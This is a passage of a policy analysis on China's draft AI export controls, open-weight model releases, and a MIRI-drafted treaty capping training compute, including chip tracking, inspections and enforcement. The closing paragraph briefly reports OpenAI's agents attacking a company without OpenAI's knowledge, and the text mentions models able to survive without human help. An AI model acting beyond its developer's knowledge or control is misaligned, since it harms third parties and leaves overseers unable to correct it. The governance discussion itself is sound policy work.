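or about 16 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. A developer could avoid the size test by stopping just short of 2 trillion parameters, but that may become a real sacrifice. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion.

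The top-ten condition is the vaguest. The ministries have not named a ranking body, and ChinaTalk points out that a weaker model could qualify just by being popular.

### Whether publishing weights is an export

MOFCOM answered this in a Q&A, which IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Under this test, using a model over the internet does not count as moving the technology, but handing over the weights does.

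| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Online service or app | Not a technology export |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Not a technology export |
| Copy on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Weights given to a foreign customer | Export, licence needed |
| Weights published for everyone | Export, with an automatic licence available |
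| Weights already public | Outside the controls |

Publishing weights therefore counts as an export, but MOFCOM intends to approve it almost as soon as the company reports it. Oddly, a company that gives its weights to one foreign hospital could face more scrutiny than one that publishes them for the whole world. MOFCOM justified the controls partly by the risk that non-state actors would obtain hacking tools, and a public download is the easiest way for them to do so.

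ChinaTalk's partial explanation is that the rules on leading models mainly protect intellectual property. A company that publishes its weights has already chosen to give much of that away. Under automatic licensing, the government would still learn of a release in advance, and officials could later make approval harder to get. Technologies on the banned list would not be eligible for automatic licensing.

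The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, and Akin still described it as a proposal five days later. One part, already in force since 16 October, requires companies to register before they export any of the listed technologies. Registration gives the government information but is not a licence. ChinaTalk thinks the requirement may extend to open releases, because the form covers exports made without a contract.

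So far, registration has not stopped companies from publishing models. On 22 October, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The same day, the Chinese company iFlytek published a model with 293 billion parameters (Global Times, *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model*, 2026).

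### What Xi Jinping has endorsed

In a speech in Shanghai in July, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", a phrase from a 2017 government plan written before large language models existed. He also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and ended by urging better measures against loss of control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. He disagrees with some observers who took the speech as a promise that China would keep publishing its best models. The October draft fits his conclusion well, since it makes publication easy while giving officials a way to restrict it.

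Beijing could have stopped earlier releases but did not, so Webster infers that officials considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Officials also had reasons to favor open models, which spread Chinese technology, help start-ups attract investors and staff, and undercut expensive American services. Customers can also run open models on their own chips, which helps companies that have too few chips to serve everyone.

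He doubts that fear of dissidents will change this policy, because the state watches the internet closely and the best models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger. When he wrote in August, Chinese models were well behind at hacking in the most recent British and American tests. GLM-5.3 has since narrowed the gap, so that reason for tolerance is weaker now.

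### What developers did before any ban

Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November, the day after the consultation closed, and kept the weights private. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, notes that earlier Qwen flagships had open weights. Alibaba has promised smaller open-weight models from the same series but given no date.

The timing suggests a link with the draft but does not prove one. Under the proposed rules, Alibaba could probably have published the model with an automatic licence. It also had an ordinary commercial reason to withhold the model, because it charges $1.50 per million input tokens and earns nothing when someone else runs a copy.

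Tencent and Moonshot chose to reduce their new models' offensive hacking abilities instead. Ding and Anderson connect these decisions to the proposed ban, but the developers may also be worried about the risks. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would be strong enough to do real harm. Zhipu had reviewed GLM-5.3's security in August, two months before the draft appeared.

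Anyone can check that Alibaba has not published Qwen4-Max's weights. The reductions at Tencent and Moonshot are much harder to confirm, and no independent test of them appears to be public. A convincing test would compare each released model with its version from before the reduction. Testers would then retrain the released model on hacking tasks and measure how much ability came back. If a few days of training restored most of it, the reduction would stop careless users but few serious attackers.

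Alibaba's claims about Qwen4-Max are also largely self-reported. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified the benchmark scores in its launch charts and that Alibaba has published no detailed technical report. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* mentions upgraded security measures, but these too need outside testing.

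### Why export controls work before publication

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, so export controls work only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. He begins with two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export them to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers.

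One letter to one company was enough to cut off every user, including Americans whom the order did not cover. The two governments define an export differently. The US government treated the use of a model on Anthropic's servers as an export, while MOFCOM's draft exempts that kind of use.

Before a model's weights are published, a government knows who holds them and can make a licence depend on safety tests, a delay or the removal of some ability. Once the weights are public, the government has no exporter to license, because someone in Brazil can copy them from someone in Poland without involving the developer or its government. American export rules generally exempt published technology, and China's draft does the same, so the law largely stops applying when control becomes impractical.

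Governments can still control what people need to use a published model, such as chips and large rented clusters. These controls limit large-scale use but do little against an attacker who needs only the ten H200s that can hold Kimi K3.

Even before a model is published, export licensing is also limited because each government can license only developers within its reach. US licensing could stop OpenAI from publishing a successor to gpt-oss, but it could not stop Zhipu, a Chinese developer, from publishing its own models.

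### The dispute in the United States

In July 2026, more than 70 companies signed a letter against prohibiting open weights. Anthropic took the opposite position. Both sides have money at stake, since free models compete with Anthropic's products and save other companies from having to buy them. That is a reason to judge the arguments separately from who makes them.

One argument for open weights is independence from the supplier. A company that runs a model on its own machines can adapt it, keep its data private and continue working if the supplier raises its prices or shuts down the service. After June's order to Anthropic, every customer of the two models lost access, while anyone with a downloaded model could carry on. Open weights also let outsiders find faults that a developer has missed or kept quiet about.

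The argument against releasing open weights is that publication is irreversible and rules out the vetting Anthropic wants for advanced biological abilities. This argument is much weaker for the large majority of models, which have no such abilities, so it is a better argument for testing models before release than for a general ban.

Some American proposals target Chinese models in particular. Senior officials have said they will investigate Chinese firms for distilling American models and may impose sanctions. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) replied that the United States was politicising technology and penalising Chinese companies on fabricated grounds.

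These measures would have different effects. Sanctions could leave a Chinese developer with less money and fewer chips for its next model. A ban on using Chinese models in the United States would protect American firms from any hidden flaws in them, but criminals would ignore it and it would not affect companies elsewhere. A ban on American open weights would bind developers that Washington can already supervise and leave more of the market to China. According to a report by MIT and Hugging Face, cited in 中評社's *中國大模型正躋身全球第一梯隊* (2025), Chinese models already had 17.1% of global open-model downloads over the preceding year, compared with 15.8% for American ones.

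### Duties for open models in Europe

The European Union's AI Act lets developers publish weights but imposes duties on those who do. A developer that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence can skip some of the usual technical documentation, but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the exemption ends and the developer has the same duties as the provider of a closed model.

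Some of these duties make little sense once the weights are published. Protecting free weights from theft is pointless, and a developer can hardly report incidents involving copies it cannot see. The duty to evaluate the model and reduce its risks therefore matters most, and the developer has to do the important part of that work before release. The largest Chinese training runs exceed the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but an order to correct such a model would not change copies people have already downloaded.

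### If the leading publishers stopped

If Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu stopped publishing weights, DeepSeek, MiniMax and iFlytek could still publish theirs, as could developers outside China, such as the Nvidia coalition that Prime Intellect joined in June. Nvidia has a good reason to support open models, because people who run their own models need chips.

Losing a leading publisher sets everyone else back only to the next best model. On the UK AI Security Institute's short hacking tasks, for example, losing GLM-5.2 would have left DeepSeek V4 Pro as the best open model, a setback of about three months. A delay of a few months can help defenders repair software, but it does not end proliferation.

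Copies already in circulation would also remain, so Zhipu couldn't withdraw GLM-5.3's ability to write exploits. Stopping open releases could only prevent the spread of abilities that open models don't yet have, such as reliable attacks on well-defended networks.

A stop by every publisher would matter far more. Suppose a new ability takes 10^26 FLOP, or about $140 million in rented chips, and a small group has $1.4 million. If better methods cut the compute needed by 3x a year, the group can train such a model itself after

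ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

At 6x a year, it takes 2.6 years. If open publication continued, the group would only have to wait for an open model to catch up, which has recently taken four to eight months. A universal stop to open publication could therefore delay small groups by roughly two to four years, if they could not steal or distil a model in the meantime. It would delay large firms and wealthy states much less, because they can already afford such a run.

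Voluntary restraint is unlikely to achieve this. If eight developers could publish a dangerous model and each had an independent 80% chance of holding back, there would be only a 17% chance that all eight did. Each developer that held back would also leave more users for the others to win. A strict Chinese licensing rule would work better than separate promises because it would bind all Chinese developers. However, MOFCOM has proposed the opposite for most open releases, and even a strict rule would not bind publishers in other countries.

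Restricting open weights would largely hurt people who have nothing to do with the danger. Safety researchers need weights for experiments such as retraining a model to see whether its safeguards survive. Small companies would depend on a few sellers, who would face less pressure to keep prices low. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes Indian firms that build on DeepSeek and Qwen and now face uncertainty about future releases and commercial use. Countries without a strong developer of their own would have to rent AI from American or Chinese companies, under rules that either government could change with little notice.

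Alibaba's plan to withhold its flagship model and publish smaller ones would avoid many of these drawbacks. Most businesses and researchers don't need a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, and attackers would lose easy access to the most capable version. But small models are improving quickly, so Alibaba would have to test each one for dangerous abilities instead of assuming it is safe because it is small.

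## A proposed international cap on training compute

China's draft controls would bind Chinese developers and American licensing mainly binds American ones, but a treaty could bind both. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, have drafted a treaty with fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until people know how to do it safely, which the researchers think could take decades. They mainly fear misalignment, but a halt would also limit what people could misuse.

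The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of its Executive Council, each with a veto. A technical body would do the daily work.

### The limits on training and chips

The treaty would sort training runs by size. The costs below use the earlier assumption of $2 per chip-hour.

| Training run | Rule | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Under $14,000 |
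| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | $14,000 to $1.4 million |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Over $1.4 million |
| Further training of a pre-trained model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | Over $140,000 |

Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so Scher and colleagues set the ban low, at 10^24 FLOP. They think models trained below that limit with 2025 methods would be safe, and they want a margin in case methods improve. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much compute as the limit, and the EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times the limit. The monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. It would also let the technical body study medium-sized models and notice if they were becoming more capable.

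The limit on further training covers models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of them had open weights. No treaty could stop people from running those open-weight models, but the limit might stop people from making them much more capable. It would do far less to prevent misuse. O'Brien and colleagues restored filtered biology knowledge to a small model with about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP of training, roughly 1/8,000 of the limit.

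A developer would have to submit its code, data and an estimate of the compute before training a model in the monitored range. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could pause a run that showed worrying abilities, and could grant exemptions for uses such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests.

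Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using fast low-precision arithmetic, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24. Governments would have 120 days to find and register the clusters in their territory. They would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

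### Why the treaty also restricts research

A fixed cap blocks less each year as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a cap that starts at C₀ has to fall after t years to

C₀ ÷ r^t.

If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, the cap must fall by a factor of 27 over three years to compensate, from 10^24 to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. If it improves 10x a year, the cap must fall by a factor of 1,000 over the same period, to 10^21 FLOP, which is below the level at which the treaty would require approval. Both rates are within the range of published estimates.

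The limit on clusters weakens in the same way. If 16 H100s take two years to train a banned model today, they would take 27 days after three years of progress at 3x a year, or about 18 hours at 10x a year. Governments would have to register ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

The treaty would therefore restrict the research that makes r so large. The restrictions would cover research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, training methods designed to work outside monitored sites, and better AI chips and ways of manufacturing them. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities. If the restrictions cut the yearly rate from 3x to 1.5x, the cap would have to fall only 3.4-fold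 in three years.

Limiting chips would probably not slow algorithmic research enough. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute their inventors had used. Either restricting researchers to eight H100s or capping their compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Nine took almost no compute to develop because they performed the same calculations more efficiently.

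These estimates leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the inventors used more compute in total. But researchers with fewer chips would use them more carefully. Chip limits may matter more in future, because the compute used to develop innovations has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s.

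### How governments would check compliance

New chips are the easiest to track. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Two or three firms dominate high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could track each chip from one of a few factories to a registered data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China's growing chip industry would add sites to monitor, but the total would still be small.

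Governments would also have to find the chips that companies have already sold. Scher and colleagues would start with the largest clusters, which could finish a banned training run soonest.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Scheduled registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
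| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The two-year schedule for the smallest clusters conflicts with the 120 days in the treaty's own text. The schedule seems more realistic.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws 70 megawatts for the chips alone, as much as a small city. It needs large transmission lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Intelligence services could probably find sites a tenth that size. For smaller ones, governments would rely on compulsory reporting, sales records, interviews with technicians and payments to owners who hand over their chips. Smuggled chips would be among the hardest to find.

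Inspectors would then have to tell whether the chips in a registered building were running an existing model or training a new one. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades methods for doing this by how close they are to being ready for use.

- Governments could already track chip shipments, inspect data centres, keep monitors on site and protect whistleblowers.
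- Moving chips into a few declared data centres, inspecting chip factories and defining the banned research would take significant further work.
- Location tracking and activity monitoring built into chips did not have even a working prototype in mid-2025.

By 2026, early prototypes of chip monitoring existed, but Barnett did not think they were secure enough for rival states to rely on.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains how some of these tools would work. A chip could prove its rough location by answering signals from servers in known places, since a quick reply means it must be near. Inspectors could limit the speed of the links between groups of chips, leaving enough capacity to send text to users but too little for the large data exchanges that training requires. They could also re-run a sample of a company's declared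 work and compare the results, but this would require a data centre that both governments trusted, and nobody has built one.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that most verification methods need years of development, but that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. Relying on such access makes a treaty possible sooner but much more intrusive. If inspectors could not determine what a group of chips was doing, the treaty would require the owner to switch them off.

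Researchers at MIRI, which wants the treaty to succeed, made all these readiness assessments. Their low ratings for chip-based monitoring are therefore more convincing than their optimism about the rest.

### Inspections and enforcement

Any member could request an inspection of a suspicious site. If the Executive Council approved the request by consensus, the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. The consensus rule would let the United States and China each veto inspections on their own territory, which looks like a serious weakness. The two governments would still have permanent monitors in each other's registered facilities and their own intelligence services, and a veto would arouse suspicion. But when an accusation was most serious, the treaty would leave them with little more than they have now.

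Verifying the research limits would depend more on people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

A country that broke the rules would first face measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, other members could sabotage its AI projects, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Members that did so would have to say publicly what would make them stop, and the rest would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters, and members could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence.

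The treaty goes this far because Scher and colleagues believe that one superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone. Even a reader who shares that belief may doubt that states would keep the promise not to retaliate, since a nuclear-armed state whose data centres had just been bombed would be under great pressure to break it.

### How governments could lose the option

Governments that reject the treaty today may want something like it later. Barnett describes 15 developments, in four groups, that could make such a treaty much harder or impossible.

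| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | None | Chips spread too widely to track; chip production spreads | Rivals stop trusting the monitoring |
| Training thresholds | Algorithmic progress; new approaches that need far less compute | Training across many small sites; failed research limits | None |
| Dangerous models | Someone trains one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can survive without human help | None | None |
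| Politics | None | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads among more states | Companies lobby against limits; states refuse inspection; threats of enforcement lack credibility |

The five developments that Barnett rates almost impossible to reverse all leave behind methods or models that people can copy. A government can buy back chips or change its mind about inspectors, but it can't withdraw a published training method from everyone who has it. Published methods for training across many small sites can't be withdrawn either, but Barnett rates this development as only difficult to reverse and suggests responses such as monitoring smaller clusters.

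A trained model is hard to eliminate. Inspectors can watch a country destroy a missile, but they can't verify that every copy of a model is gone, including any made before they arrived. If a model were catastrophically dangerous, Barnett would therefore monitor how its developer runs models and watch for copies leaving the developer, but he warns that even this might come too late.

In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought people could safely keep using existing models without close monitoring. The Hugging Face attack and GLM-5.3's skill at writing exploits have weakened that assumption, although neither shows that a current model could cause a catastrophe by itself. If one could, a cap would come too late to contain it but could still prevent more capable successors.

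Barnett doubts that anyone will recognise the point of no return in advance, so he recommends cheap preparations now. Governments could start tracking chips, keep chip production concentrated and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. These steps would also be useful for much milder policies, so a government need not accept MIRI's view of superintelligence to take them.

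### Would rivals agree?

Scher and colleagues concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before someone else did. The coalition would therefore need to include almost every country with a serious AI industry. It would reward members with access to chips and deny it to other countries.

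The terms could seem unfair to both the United States and China. American companies would have to let Chinese inspectors into their data centres and would lose the advantage of being able to afford much larger training runs. China would have to accept a freeze while American companies held the strongest models. Both countries have military computers that they would not want foreigners to examine. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, but a rival would worry most about those sites. Taiwan is another difficulty, because China claims the island and TSMC, which makes most of the chips, is based there. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which international inspectors visit Taiwan's nuclear facilities even though Taiwan has not joined the relevant treaty.

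### Surveillance, research and lost benefits

The treaty would give governments new powers to track researchers and monitor private computers, and some governments would surely abuse those powers. An official who wanted to watch a troublesome scientist could claim to be checking for banned research. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, so governments could end up watching far more people than the 5,000 at the top companies.

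Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous for freedom, because a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligence. They propose narrow powers, transparency and international oversight. Their argument holds only if superintelligence could realistically be built while the treaty is in force, whereas the surveillance would begin at once and might last for decades.

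The research limits would also be hard to define, because a method that makes training cheaper for a hospital makes it cheaper for everyone. The closest precedent is American law on nuclear weapons, which since 1946 has treated certain information as secret from the moment someone creates it, even in private work. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates freedom of speech, and the government dropped the best-known test case in 1979. AI research is far more widespread than nuclear research was in 1946, and much of it is already public.

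People could go on using existing AI systems, so the main loss would be the benefits of later ones. The ban would be broad enough to cover Evo 2, whose largest version took more than twice as much compute as the cap would allow. The Arc Institute would have needed an exemption to train it. The technical body could grant one for medical research, but either superpower could veto it.

A freeze might help defenders against hackers for a time. Restricted American models still beat open ones at long attacks, and under a freeze the makers of open models could not train much stronger successors. Defenders would keep their advantage as long as nobody published or stole the restricted models' weights.

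Scher and colleagues accept these costs because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. Many people would agree if the chance is that high. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome if AI surpassed humans at every task, so most gave a lower figure. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, or expects a five-year pause to be enough, has much less reason to accept decades of restrictions.

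### Where the nuclear comparison fits

Nuclear arms control shows that enemies can accept intrusive checks. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the START treaty in 1991, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in its first few years. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Limits on quantity also have precedents, such as the two superpowers' 1974 agreement to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

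Chips resemble nuclear material in some ways that are useful for a treaty. They are expensive physical objects that come from a few suppliers, large quantities need conspicuous buildings, and a treaty can offer access to their peaceful uses as a reward for joining.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails once a model exists. Someone who steals the model's weights needs only a few chips to run it, while a stolen bomb design still requires uranium or plutonium. The compute needed for a given capability also falls threefold each year, unlike the material needed for a bomb. At that rate, it would fall almost 20,000-fold over nine years, which is how long START took to negotiate, with interruptions.

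The cap that Scher and colleagues propose would also have to work better than nuclear treaties have. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states low, but India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs outside it, and North Korea withdrew and built its own. The world has so far survived those failures, but if Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, it would not survive a single similar failure of the cap.

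### Alternatives to a cap

Barnett and colleagues also describe a simpler agreement that would stop the production of new AI chips. Rivals could easily verify that a few dozen advanced factories had closed, without examining what anyone's computers were doing. The agreement would leave existing chips in use and might not restrict research, so it would slow AI less reliably. It would also hurt customers who need new chips for harmless work.

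Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed relying on deterrence instead. Under their 2025 plan, as Barnett and colleagues summarise it, states would threaten to sabotage any rival project that was about to produce a destabilising AI system. The three call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The plan also includes export controls and better security for model weights and research secrets, to keep dangerous systems from terrorists and other rogue actors.

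Deterrence is easier to start than a compute cap because it needs no treaty or foreign inspectors. It also suits a world where a few large firms and states do the most dangerous work in a few big data centres. But a government would have to know how close a rival was to a dangerous system, and the Hugging Face case showed that even OpenAI could misunderstand what its own models were doing. A false alarm could lead to an attack on a harmless project. Deterrence would also have to stop states from finishing a system that nobody has clearly defined, which is harder than deterring them from using nuclear weapons they already have. It would do nothing about a model whose weights were already public.

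MIRI's proposed treaty also relies on threats, but it would first give states agreed limits and a way to settle disputes. If inspections worked, they would make false alarms less likely. That seems to be an advantage over deterrence alone, although it depends on trust between rivals, which deterrence is not meant to require.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments are discussing much smaller steps. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reports that officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September. Days later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a regular exchange on the risks and benefits of advanced AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected a meeting by November. The leaders also agreed on a channel for reporting AI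 incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen the following week, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). None of this limits training, and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

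Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical route to a treaty that begins with similar steps, though they stress that it is hard to predict how such talks would go. In their scenario, the two powers first share information and set up secure lines of communication, then notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate a cap. The incident channel would come early in that scenario. It could have been useful in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked a company without OpenAI's knowledge, because a government that traces such an attack to another country needs to learn quickly whether anyone ordered it.
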